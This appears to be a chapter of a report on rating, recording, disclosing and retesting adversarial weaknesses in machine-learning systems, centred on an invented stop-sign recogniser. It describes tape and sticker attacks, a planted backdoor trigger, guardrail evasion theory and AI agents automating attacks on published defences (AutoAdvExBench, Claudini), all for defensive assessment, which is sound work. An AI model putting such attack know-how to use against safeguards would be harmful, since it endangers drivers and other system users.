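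OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it for ten features that can make an AI agent more dangerous, for the current threat and for any mitigations. According to the security company Spektion, AIVSS was at version 0.8 in mid-2026 and still at an early stage. The agent features would add little for a recogniser that only reports signs. OWASP's document includes a caveat about ordinal scales that applies to most of the scores in this section. On an ordinal scale, 8 is worse than 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so adding or multiplying scores can produce meaningless rankings.

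### Decision trees instead of scores

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. An organisation that runs a vulnerable system answers questions about whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or has shown how to, how exposed the system is, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and how badly it could affect people's safety and the organisation's work. The tree turns the answers into one of four actions: defer, fix on the normal schedule, fix sooner, or fix immediately.

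A manager can see which answer led to the decision, and two people who disagree can find the question they disagree on. The decision tree also doesn't require an estimate of the probability of attack. Somebody must still decide in advance which answers justify which action, and that is a value judgement, like choosing the weights in a score. The tree has only four outcomes, so many findings will tie, and a team with 200 findings may still need another way to sort them.

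### Ranking three findings

Suppose the assessors have found three weaknesses in the recogniser. Tape over part of a sign stops the warning on nine approaches out of ten. A contributor to the public dataset could plant the yellow-square backdoor, although nobody has found it in the current model. Anyone who breaks into the update server can change the confidence threshold in every car, because the configuration file has no digital signature. When the assessors tried this on a test car, the warnings stopped.

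A simple score multiplies feasibility, success rate and impact, as FRAME does, but without FRAME's rescaling. All three weaknesses could cause a death, so each gets the maximum impact of 1.

| Finding | Feasibility | Success rate | Score out of 10 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape | 0.9 | 90% | 8.1 | 1 |
| Backdoor | 0.4 | 80% | 3.2 | 2 |
| Changed threshold | 0.1 | 100% | 1.0 | 3 |

The other method is a small decision tree in the style of SSVC. It sorts weaknesses by whether they could kill someone, whether one action could affect many cars in different places, and whether anybody has shown that the attack works.

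| Finding | Could kill | Affects many places | Shown to work | Action | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fix immediately | 1 |
| Backdoor | Yes | Yes | No | Fix before the next release | 2 |
| Tape | Yes | No | Yes | Put on the normal schedule | 3 |

The score and the tree rank the attacks in exactly opposite orders. Tape comes first by score because it is easy, but last in the tree because each piece affects one sign. CVSS 3.1 gives a third order: 7.5 for the backdoor, 6.5 for the tape if its vector is "adjacent", and 4.9 for the threshold if the intruder needs high privileges.

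The tree seems more trustworthy here for the top of the list, because the carmaker can check how many cars a configuration file reaches and whether the test worked, while the score depends on a guess of 0.1 for breaking into the server. If someone found an unpatched flaw in the server and raised that guess to 0.9, the threshold would score 9.0 and overtake the tape. However, the tree would leave tape on the normal schedule even if vandalism were already common. Adding SSVC's question about active exploitation would fix this, because the answer, and therefore the action, would change if people began taping over signs for fun.

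### Choosing what to fix

Planning fixes takes more than a ranking of weaknesses, because fixes require different amounts of work and some address several weaknesses at once. Suppose the carmaker has 80 engineer-weeks and these options.

| Mitigation | Works against | Engineer-weeks | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the configuration file | Changed threshold | 3 | Someone who steals or misuses the signing key |
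| Limit uploads and check public photographs | Backdoor | 15 | Poison from trusted photographs or the downloaded starting network |
| Add a map of stop signs | Tape, backdoor, mud | 60 | Signs missing from the map |
| Adversarial training | Small changes to pixels | 40 | All three findings, plus more everyday misses |

The first three options take 78 weeks and address all three findings. Adversarial training would use up the time needed for the map and leave the tape attack as easy as before, even though it might produce the most impressive laboratory result.

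Accounting for the time each fix takes also brings the two rankings closer together. If each fix removed the whole score of every finding it works against, signing the file would remove 1.0 / 3, or 0.33 points per week. Checking the photographs would remove 0.21, and adding the map would remove (8.1 + 3.2) / 60, or 0.19. This order matches the decision tree's. The result isn't robust, because a map that took 30 weeks would come first with 0.38, and the scores are too rough for such precise division. But the file needs a signature under either method, because signing it takes only three weeks and protects the whole fleet.

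The carmaker then has to assess the risk that remains after each fix. If the car warns the driver when either the camera or the map reports a sign, but brakes only when both do, tape no longer prevents the warning but still prevents automatic braking. A driver who hears the warning has a chance to stop, so the situation is easier to control, but a collision would be just as severe. If 2% of stop signs are missing from the map, tape on one of those would work as well as before, and a vandal might guess that newly built junctions are a good place to find them.

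Someone with the authority to delay the release has to decide whether that risk is acceptable, because no score can determine it. They need to know who could be hurt and what further protection would cost. If the risk is unacceptable, the carmaker can update the map more often or stop offering the function on roads the map doesn't cover. The team should also re-rank the remaining findings after each fix, because once tape stops working, an attacker will look for the next easiest method.

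## How findings are recorded and disclosed

The people who act on a finding depend on the written record because they have seldom watched the tests. They include the manager who decides whether to delay a release and the supplier's engineers, who must reproduce a failure before they can fix it. An entry such as "Tape defeats the warning" is of little use to them because it omits which version failed, how often, and whether the car stopped anyway.

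### A complete record

The carmaker might record the tape attack as follows. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | SR-014: tape across a stop sign prevents the warning and automatic braking |
| Model version | Recogniser 3.2, with the hash of its file; threshold 0.8; five-image rule; car software 7.1 |
| Data version | Supplier's training set of September 2026, including the public dataset as copied on 1 August |
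| Threat model | A vandal who wants cars to miss one sign, knows nothing about the model, and can reach the sign but not the car |
| Attack and effort | One strip of grey tape, 10 cm wide, across the lettering; an untrained tester found it in four hours, on the third pattern tried |
| Result | No warning on 9 of 10 daytime approaches at 50 km/h (95% confidence interval 55% to 99.7%); with the same tape on the post, no warning on 0 of 10 |
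| System effect | The car crossed the line without braking on all nine approaches |
| Rating | Severe impact, high feasibility (4 points), risk value 5 |
| Mitigation | Add a map of stop signs; warn if either source reports a sign, brake if both do |
| Residual risk | No automatic braking at taped signs; no warning either at the 2% of signs missing from the map |
| Owner | Head of driver assistance; the safety board decides whether to accept the residual risk |
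| Not tested | Night, rain, other speeds, other car models, other colours of tape, whether drivers notice the tape |

The model entry includes the threshold and the five-image rule because changing either could alter the result without changing the network.

The interval is wide because there were only ten approaches with the tape, so the 90% figure is too imprecise to use in calculations. The results are still enough to show that the attack works. If the tape had no effect, the chance that all nine missed warnings would fall in the taped group would be about 1 in 17,000.

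The last row lists what the team could not assess, as the Sandia report advises. Teams should also fill in the effort honestly. Recording only the strip of tape that worked, and not the two patterns that failed, makes the attack look slightly easier than it was.

### How an open finding weakens an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Nuclear operators, railways and air-traffic controllers already use them. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a method for building an assurance case for a machine-learning component. A team using AMLAS starts with a safety claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The team also records the context and assumptions on which the argument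 depends.

AMLAS has six stages, and each contributes part of the argument. For the recogniser, the claims might look like this.

| Stage | Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The team knows how a missed sign could injure someone | Hazard analysis of the braking function |
| Requirements | Detecting signs from 40 metres, even with a tenth of the sign covered, keeps the car safe | Braking calculations |
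| Data | The photographs represent the signs that cars will meet | Dataset records and label checks |
| Learning | The supplier chose and trained a suitable model | Training logs and comparisons of candidates |
| Verification | The model meets the requirements on signs it has not seen | Accuracy and attack tests |
| Deployment | The installed model still meets the car's safety requirements | Whole approaches on a test track |

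If the tape covers less than a tenth of the sign, SR-014 contradicts the verification and deployment claims, which is worse than having no evidence. If nobody had tried tape, the team would mark these claims "undeveloped", meaning that they still need support. The test instead gives the team reason to believe that they are false, and another thousand correctly read clean signs would not change that. The argument needs all six claims, so strong evidence for the other four cannot make up for the failure.

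The team has several legitimate responses. Paterson and colleagues expect developers to return to the robustness requirements after a failed verification, and then to the data, perhaps to collect more photographs of damaged signs. The carmaker could also restrict the function to roads on the map, or base the argument on both the map and the camera. The carmaker shouldn't simply delete the requirement about covered signs. That would remove the contradiction from the diagram but leave the car just as easy to fool, so a reviewer should ask to see earlier versions of the requirements.

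AMLAS takes its requirements from hazard identification and risk analysis, so an attack finding enters the safety argument only if somebody has connected it to a hazard. A team worried about the yellow-square backdoor should add a separate claim that nobody has poisoned the training photographs, because a claim that they are representative doesn't cover tampering.

### One public note for every classifier

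The carmaker's own records do not help another company that bought the same recogniser. Companies can look up weaknesses in ordinary software in public catalogues, but security specialists disagree about whether those catalogues should include weaknesses in trained models.

On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published vulnerability note VU#425163 on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks. According to the note, an attacker who can influence the inputs can force such a classifier to make arbitrary mistakes. The known attacks took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time. The examples include altered recordings that speech software transcribes wrongly and the road stickers that made a Tesla change lanes.

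CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training and several layers of protection around the model, and warned that cleaning up inputs and hiding gradients both fail against an attacker who expects them. It notified no vendors because the flaw was not specific to any product.

The note's general warning has held up well, but its formal version, in which an attacker can find a misclassified input within an arbitrary distance of the original, seems too strong. If that includes very small distances, verification tools have since disproved the claim for some networks and images. A narrower claim, that every such classifier tested so far fails on some realistic input, would have been easier to defend.

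### What counts as one vulnerability

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) examines what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. Much of the security industry organises its work around these identifiers. A scanner typically works out which version of a product is running and looks up the identifiers for that version. When US federal rules require agencies to patch known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean having a CVE identifier.

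Under the 2020 CVE rules, flaws that people could fix independently got separate identifiers, so two web browsers with the same kind of memory error got one each. But if nobody could implement a communication protocol securely, the protocol got a single identifier that covered every product using it. Gradient descent appeared to fall under the second rule, since nobody knew a secure way to train a network with it. A single identifier would have covered products ranging from spam filters to cars.

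Spring and colleagues concluded that the rules favoured giving the note an identifier, but several CERT/CC analysts disagreed. They argued that nobody owns gradient descent, so nobody is responsible for repairing it, and that attackers cannot reach the inputs of every trained model. They also argued that many organisations have policies requiring them to fix anything with an identifier promptly, which would be impossible here. The analysts preferred to call the problem a *weakness*, a general type of flaw that MITRE lists separately in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The paper leaves the disagreement unresolved.

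Spring and colleagues also consider assigning vulnerability numbers to individual trained models. Their example is a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two widely available object detectors. An entry for those two models could include concrete advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, which an attacker would need a heat pattern to fool. But developers had rewritten one of the detectors for several programming frameworks, and it is unclear which copies should share a number. Every model known at the time could also be fooled by someone who understood its defences, so every released model would have an open entry. Spring and colleagues nevertheless expected no more than several hundred new entries a year, which looks far too low if every released model needs one.

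A *fix* is also hard to define for machine-learning components. For ordinary software, a fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, while a mitigation makes the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful. A map of stop signs is clearly a mitigation. A retrained recogniser that reads the taped sign is harder to classify, because it might fail again if the tape moves five centimetres.

Apple offers a precedent for treating retraining as a fix. It closed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID, by "improving Face ID machine learning models". It released no details, so outsiders can't tell how different an attack would have to be to succeed again. The carmaker can avoid this uncertainty by testing new tape patterns before it closes SR-014, and by listing those patterns in the record.

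Severity scores are little help with a general flaw. Spring and colleagues gave the note a trial CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum, because they scored for the worst reasonable use of an algorithm, which includes driving a car.

### The case against identifiers for models

The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also publishes models, opposes assigning CVE identifiers to models in most cases. Its article *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model that misreads an altered stop sign is applying its parameters as trained, and that the fault lies with the application that failed to detect or limit the malicious input. The article compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a web form. The database works as designed, and the website is at fault for passing the commands to it.

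The comparison only partly holds, because web developers can reliably keep commands out of a database query, but nobody has a reliable filter for adversarial images, and a car has to process whatever is on the road. Telling the carmaker that its application should have caught the tape doesn't give it a method for doing so.

NVIDIA's better argument is that an identifier should help somebody find and repair a particular problem, and an entry stating that a model is open to adversarial inputs would apply equally to every other model. The article makes an exception for a deliberately planted backdoor, since it sits in a specific file that users can find and replace.

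Applied to the recogniser, this test gives sensible results.

| Finding | Can somebody repair it separately? | Suitable public record |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned configuration file | Yes, with a software update | CVE identifier for the car's software |
| Yellow-square backdoor found in a delivered model | Yes, by replacing that model | CVE identifier for that model version |
| Tape over a sign | Only partly, by adding a map | Existing weakness entry, plus a safety notice for the affected cars |

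Other carmakers need an entry for the backdoor so they can learn that they have installed the same file, though a supplier might prefer not to have one.

### What the catalogues cover now

The CVE programme has moved towards NVIDIA's position without excluding models outright. In January 2025 its AI working group was still drafting a position on AI-related flaws, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). Two weeks later, the board heard that the group's members had given "surprisingly mixed" answers when asked which cases deserved identifiers. By October the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products, and it told the board that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The draft concentrated on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text mislead a language model, and on model files that run malicious code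 when a program loads them. These cases give little guidance on how to handle a taped sign.

Version 4.20 of the CWE list, from April 2026, groups 17 weaknesses that matter for AI products in MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. Thirteen are ordinary software weaknesses, and four are specific to AI. Of those four, CWE-1039 covers recognition systems that mishandle inputs altered to deceive them, and the other three concern generative models. None of the four describes poisoning or model extraction as such. MITRE explains that attacks on AI are still difficult to separate from the weaknesses that make them possible.

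Version 5.0 followed on 28 October 2026. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced 16 new weaknesses across the whole list and a way to record in an entry the phase of AI development in which a weakness arises or can be detected. An assessor should therefore search the new version before recording that a poisoning finding has no match.

Other organisations have proposed procedures that don't depend on settling the argument about identifiers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA released a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents between companies and governments. Cisco, which took part in an exercise to refine the playbook, expects it to speed up coordination. In November 2025 an industry coalition published an AI incident response framework and guidance on signing models (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing*, 2025).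 The same month, OpenAI (2025) set out when it assigns CVE identifiers for vulnerabilities in its own products. Its policy covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data.

Any new kind of entry will add to an already heavy workload. The catalogue received an average of 132 new records a day in 2025 and 174 a day in early 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). More than 700 people registered for a July 2026 forum on flaws that AI tools discover. Participants reported that repairs were lagging behind discovery and that it was often hard to tell which products contained a flawed component, according to the CVE Program (2026). It would be even harder to tell which products contain a flawed model, because many companies don't list models among their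 assets.

### Inventories of models and data

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. A machine-learning version adds the models and the data behind them. According to TechInformed, the G7 countries have drawn up a structure with seven groups of information: the document itself, the overall system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators.

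If the operators of the public dataset announce that one account uploaded poisoned photographs between 20 and 31 July, a carmaker whose inventory lists the copy of 1 August knows within minutes that recogniser 3.2 may be affected. If the inventory also names the downloaded network from which the supplier started training, the carmaker can check that network against reports of backdoored models. A carmaker without an inventory has to ask the supplier, which may take weeks to answer or may not have kept the information.

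Inventories can also expose gaps before anything goes wrong. If an entry reads "road photographs, various sources", the supplier probably can't trace its data, and the buyer has good reason to ask more questions before signing the contract.

An inventory doesn't show whether the listed data are clean or how the model behaves under attack. The buyer also has to trust that the list is complete. A supplier could leave out a dataset deliberately, or may not know what went into a network it downloaded. Spring and colleagues expected some vendors to resist even naming their algorithms because they consider the choice intellectual property. A contract can address this objection by having the supplier give the full list to the carmaker's assessors in confidence.

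Digital signatures fill one of these gaps. The OASIS Open guidance is meant to let a buyer check where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it since. With both an inventory and a signature, the carmaker can confirm that the file in the car is the one listed in the inventory. But if the supplier signed a model that already contained a backdoor, the signature will still be valid.

### What authorities ask to see

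The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for much of this material before it allows a medical device to be sold. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe the model, the training and test data, performance in relevant groups of patients, and plans for monitoring the device in use. The guidance lists data poisoning, model theft and evasion among the threats to consider. US law separately requires makers of connected devices to supply a software bill of materials and a plan for handling and disclosing vulnerabilities found after sale. The maker of the insulin-dose system would therefore need a version of the record above that covers glucose readings instead of road signs. The legally required bill of materials covers software components, so it might omit training data.

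Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no numerical threshold, such as a minimum robust accuracy, so providers must justify their own. This makes the threat model and test results the most important parts of the technical documentation.

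Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as safety components in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers should check the amended text before relying on either set of dates. Cars fall under the EU's vehicle-approval rules, so Article 15 doesn't apply directly to the stop-sign recogniser, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those rules.

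The newest international standard is ISO/IEC 27090:2026, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 14 October 2026. It describes threats specific to AI, their consequences, and ways to detect and reduce them. According to ISO27001security's unofficial commentary, *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion and model theft, with about a page of advice on each. An annex maps attacks to assets and life-cycle stages, and could serve as a checklist for the "not tested" row.

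A page per threat is too little to design a test from. The commentary also finds that the standard largely leaves out accidents and insiders. This is a serious omission for model buyers, because a supplier's own staff are in the best position to plant a backdoor that scanners miss. The standard offers only guidance, so a supplier that says it "follows ISO/IEC 27090" tells the carmaker very little about how well its model resists attack.

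### Whether to publish the details

Security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor about a flaw privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. Machine-learning researchers have tended to publish attacks without warning anyone. Spring and colleagues predicted that the two customs would clash, since academics face pressure to publish quickly. They cite OpenAI's staged, six-month release of its GPT-2 language model as a sign that machine-learning groups can accept delay.

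There are good reasons to publish the flaw. Other carmakers may use the same recogniser, and no public list shows which ones, so a private warning may not reach them. Drivers need to know when they shouldn't rely on the braking function. Outside researchers can check whether a repair works, and a supplier has more reason to hurry when its customers know about the problem. Keeping the flaw secret also doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who has already found it.

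Publishing a finding can give attackers most of what they need. For example, once anyone can print a working sticker, the attack's risk value rises from 3 to 5 and stays there until the cars are fixed, which may take months if the model needs retraining.

How much to withhold depends on the finding. Keeping the tape attack secret would achieve little, because anyone can think of covering a sign. The unsigned configuration file exposes the whole fleet and is quick to repair, so the carmaker should repair it before publishing. The sensitive detail of the backdoor is its trigger, a yellow square. The carmaker can announce which model version is compromised without revealing the trigger, then go back to an older version if it has good evidence that the older one is clean.

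Waiting until every car is updated before publishing the details would be a mistake. Suppose an update reaches 180,000 of 200,000 cars in the first month and the remaining 20,000 over the following year. Withholding the details for the first month protects most of the fleet, but continuing for the rest of the year would protect only the remaining tenth and leave other carmakers uninformed. Attackers can also compare the old and new files once the update is out, so they may find the vulnerability before the year ends.

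Disclosure is harder for medical devices because a hospital may have to test an update before installing it, and a patient who depends on the insulin-dose system can't just switch it off. The manufacturer can still warn users early if it gives them a way to reduce the risk in the meantime, such as confirming unusually large doses by hand or setting a lower maximum dose on the pump. It can give the technical details to hospitals and regulators in confidence, and set a date for publishing them so that the delay doesn't become permanent.

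## How long an assessment stays valid

The record of the tape attack names version 3.2 of the recogniser. Three months later the supplier delivers version 3.3, and nobody yet knows whether the attack still works. Certification traditionally avoids this problem by approving a design that the manufacturer then leaves unchanged. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on medical AI, describes the underlying assumption that the system stays the same throughout its life. Security engineers expect somebody to find a new attack eventually, so in their view even an unchanged product can become less safe.

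If a test showed that tape could fool version 3.2 of a model, that remains true of version 3.2, and a certificate for a model file remains true of that file. The results of failed attacks go out of date much faster. If a team tried for a month and couldn't fool a model, that result depends on the attacks and tools the team had during that month.

### What should trigger a retest

The carmaker could adopt a rule for each kind of change. The deadlines here are only suggestions.

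| Change | Results in doubt | Retest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Everything that depends on the parameters, including certificates and backdoor scans | Before release, scan the new file and repeat the attacks, redesigning any that were calculated from the old model |
| New sensor | Tests with stickers and tape, and proofs about the old image format | Before sale, repeat whole approaches with the new camera, with and without known attacks |
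| Changed environment | Ordinary accuracy and how easily attackers can reach signs | Retest before entering a new country, or when missed signs exceed a limit set in advance |
| New attack | Earlier failures to fool the model | Within two weeks, decide whether anyone in the threat model could use it, and if so adapt it and try it |
| Leaked model | Ratings that treat the model as confidential | Re-rate the same day with 0 points for knowledge, and run white-box tests if nobody has done so |

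A sticker calculated from version 3.2 of a model exploits details of that version's parameters. If its success rate falls from 60% to 10% on the retrained version 3.3, the new model may be more robust, or the sticker may simply be out of date. The team has to run the search again on the new model to find out. Strips of tape aren't calculated from the model, so the team can reuse them.

A changed environment is harder to notice because nobody announces it. For medical devices, the monitoring plans in the FDA's 2025 draft guidance are meant to detect data drift, a change in the inputs over time, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. A carmaker with a map of stop signs could count how often its cars fail to detect a mapped sign, but a fleet-wide average would hide most attacks. If the fleet passes a million signs a day and misses one in a thousand, it misses about 1,000 a day. Tape on one sign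 that 50 cars pass each day might add 45 misses, within the normal daily variation for the fleet. Those 45 would stand out against the 0.05 misses expected at that sign, so the carmaker should count misses for each sign separately.

### NIST's proof about guardrails

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that it presented as support for replacing "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating. The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, lead author on NIST's taxonomy of attacks. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) considers chatbots and AI agents that contain information their operators want to withhold, such as instructions for making a bomb. Guardrails are the filters and rules that block forbidden requests.

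Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker C, which returns 1 only if a statement T is true and C can verify a proof p of it. The main theorem is that for any such checker there is a true statement T for which:

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

This version assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of any length. It also requires infinitely many forbidden prompts, which Vassilev gets by adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt. A second version covers real systems, which accept only a limited amount of text. It assumes these systems have far fewer rules than there are possible attacks.

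The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Let x be a forbidden prompt, and let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose a program goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts T. If n is 1,000,000, it takes 20 bits to write down, and suppose the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits. If the program ever printed a prompt, a 10,020-bit program would have output a prompt that the checker had verified needs more than 1,000,000 bits. The checker can therefore never accept such a statement, even though many are true.

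The proof in the December 2025 version doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, because T is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. A chatbot that refused every request would be useless, but no prompt would get past it, so a theorem that rules out robust guardrails would need an assumption about usefulness. If prompts have a maximum length, an operator could in principle list all the forbidden ones, though the list would be impossibly long in practice.

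Vassilev applies the result to systems of any design that hold undesirable information users might extract through prompts. The stop-sign recogniser takes no prompts and holds no such information, so the conclusion, even if sound, would not apply to it. The theorem also doesn't contradict certificates, because they cover only attacks within a stated limit.

NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. It recommends constant red-teaming to find new attacks, continuous updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. For a perception component, the long record of defences broken by adaptive attacks is a better reason than the proof to keep testing.

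### AI agents as attack researchers

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to test this. They searched 612,495 papers for defences against adversarial images and managed to run the code from 46 of them, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 tidier ones from a self-study course. An AI agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change each pixel. It succeeds if it cuts the defended model's accuracy to less than half the normal level.

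The first two rows below come from the original March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, and the others come from the later version presented at the ICML 2025 conference.

| Agent | Research code broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

Most failures happened before the attack began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences running in a suitable form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack then worked on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. None of the agents in the original version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. These failures are largely programming problems, and agents have become much better at programming since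 2025, so current ones would probably break more defences. Attempts were cheap, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

Agents can invent attacks as well as apply known ones. In *Claudini*, they discovered new algorithms for attacking language models, one of which succeeded up to 80% of the time on a test where existing methods succeeded less than 50% of the time. Neither *Claudini* nor AutoAdvExBench shows that an agent can design an adversarial sticker that works after printing, at different distances and in the rain. The agents in AutoAdvExBench changed digital images and had the defence's complete code.

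The carmaker can still calculate how such help would change its ratings. If the model has leaked, the sticker attack has a score of 14. An agent that lets a proficient engineer do in a week what used to take an expert a month would reduce expertise from 6 points to 3 and time from 4 to 1. With 4 points for access to the sign, the total would be 8, raising feasibility from medium to high and the risk value from 4 to 5. The reduction in either expertise or time would be enough to have this effect, because 14 is the lowest score in the medium band. If the model were still confidential, the same help would cut the score from 21 to 15, which is medium.

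The carmaker can test these assumed reductions by giving a proficient engineer an AI agent, the model file and one week, then trying the resulting sticker on a test track. If the sticker works, the new rating is justified. If it fails, the team has a dated result that it should check again when better agents appear.

### AI-assisted attacks on ordinary computers

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attacks on ordinary computer systems. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining agent software, originally designed for red teams, with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. These tools search quickly and thoroughly and cost little to run, but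 they are noisy, so they are easy to detect. The agency found no new kinds of weakness and judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. In December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on the same subject.

This matters for the carmaker's update server, where an intruder could change the confidence threshold in every car. The NCSC warns that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The carmaker should therefore re-rate the attack routes through its own and its supplier's networks. It should keep the sticker score as it is until it has evidence about stickers, since none of this is evidence that they have become easier to design.

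### Approving changes in advance

The FDA lets medical device manufacturers request approval for some future changes along with the device itself. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a three-part plan in which the manufacturer lists the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

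The permission is narrow. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes per plan, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to carry them out exactly as planned. The maker of the insulin-dose system could list retraining on new glucose readings. But if someone found an unexpected way to falsify readings, a new filter against it probably wouldn't be on the list, and the company might need a new submission for an urgent fix.

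*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and its developers had to show before release that it performed no worse than the original in subgroups of patients. These are sensible tests of accuracy, but a model with a backdoor could pass them all. Manufacturers should also include attack tests and a backdoor scan in the plan.

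*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) found such plans in only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. The FDA issued its final guidance on them only in December of that year, so the number may well have grown since.

### Updating a TARA across suppliers

UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to have a process that keeps the risk assessment current. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, found that the standard gives little help with this, mentioning only in a side note that a team can update threat scenarios when it evaluates a security event.

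They propose that when a newly discovered weakness fits a known attack path, the team should update that path's feasibility and risk ratings. If it fits none, the team has overlooked a threat. Similarly, an incident that matches a known damage scenario may change that scenario's impact rating, and any other incident calls for a new scenario. For example, a leaked recogniser would change the rating of an existing path. Reports of cars braking for a stop sign printed on a rucksack would require a new scenario if the team had considered only missed signs.

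The carmaker can't do all this alone, because the supplier knows how the model changed and the carmaker knows what the car does with its output. Companies usually share as little of a TARA as possible because the contents are sensitive, and Grimm and colleagues knew of no common format for exchanging one. In *An Orchestration Model for TARA across Vehicle Manufacturers and Suppliers*, Song, Woo and colleagues (2026) point out that suppliers may also use different rating methods. In their model, each supplier analyses its own system, and the carmaker combines the results and re-rates the impacts for the whole vehicle. For example, the recogniser's supplier might rate a lost detection "moderate" because its product only sends a message, and the carmaker would raise that to "severe" because the message triggers the brakes.

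Song and colleagues applied the model to one control unit in a virtual vehicle, and experts judged that it made the analysis more consistent and easier to trace. The trial doesn't show how well the model would work when an attack is under way and a supplier is slow to answer. A purchase contract could help by setting a deadline for reporting changes and leaks.

### The case against constant updating

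Every update changes a product that people already rely on. A retrained recogniser might read taped signs better but miss more signs at dusk. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that testing misses. With four updates a year, the chance of at least one such fault is about 8%, and with monthly updates it is about 22%. Each retraining also gives an attacker another chance to poison the data. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes regulators' related concern that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed.

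Re-approval takes time too. Almarie and colleagues report a median review time of 151 days for devices that took the 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to a device already on the market. For the De Novo route, used for new types of device, the median was 372 days. If a company retrained its model every three months and each version needed a typical 510(k) review, it would submit the next version before receiving a decision on the previous one.

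These are good arguments against frequent retraining, but not against frequent testing. The carmaker can try each new attack on version 3.2 without changing the software in customers' cars. Many repairs, such as signing the configuration file or adding a map of stop signs, don't change the model. They need their own tests, but they don't put every earlier result about the network in doubt. The carmaker could reasonably ask its supplier to retrain once a year instead of every three months, and sooner only if a test or an incident reveals a danger that nothing else can fix.

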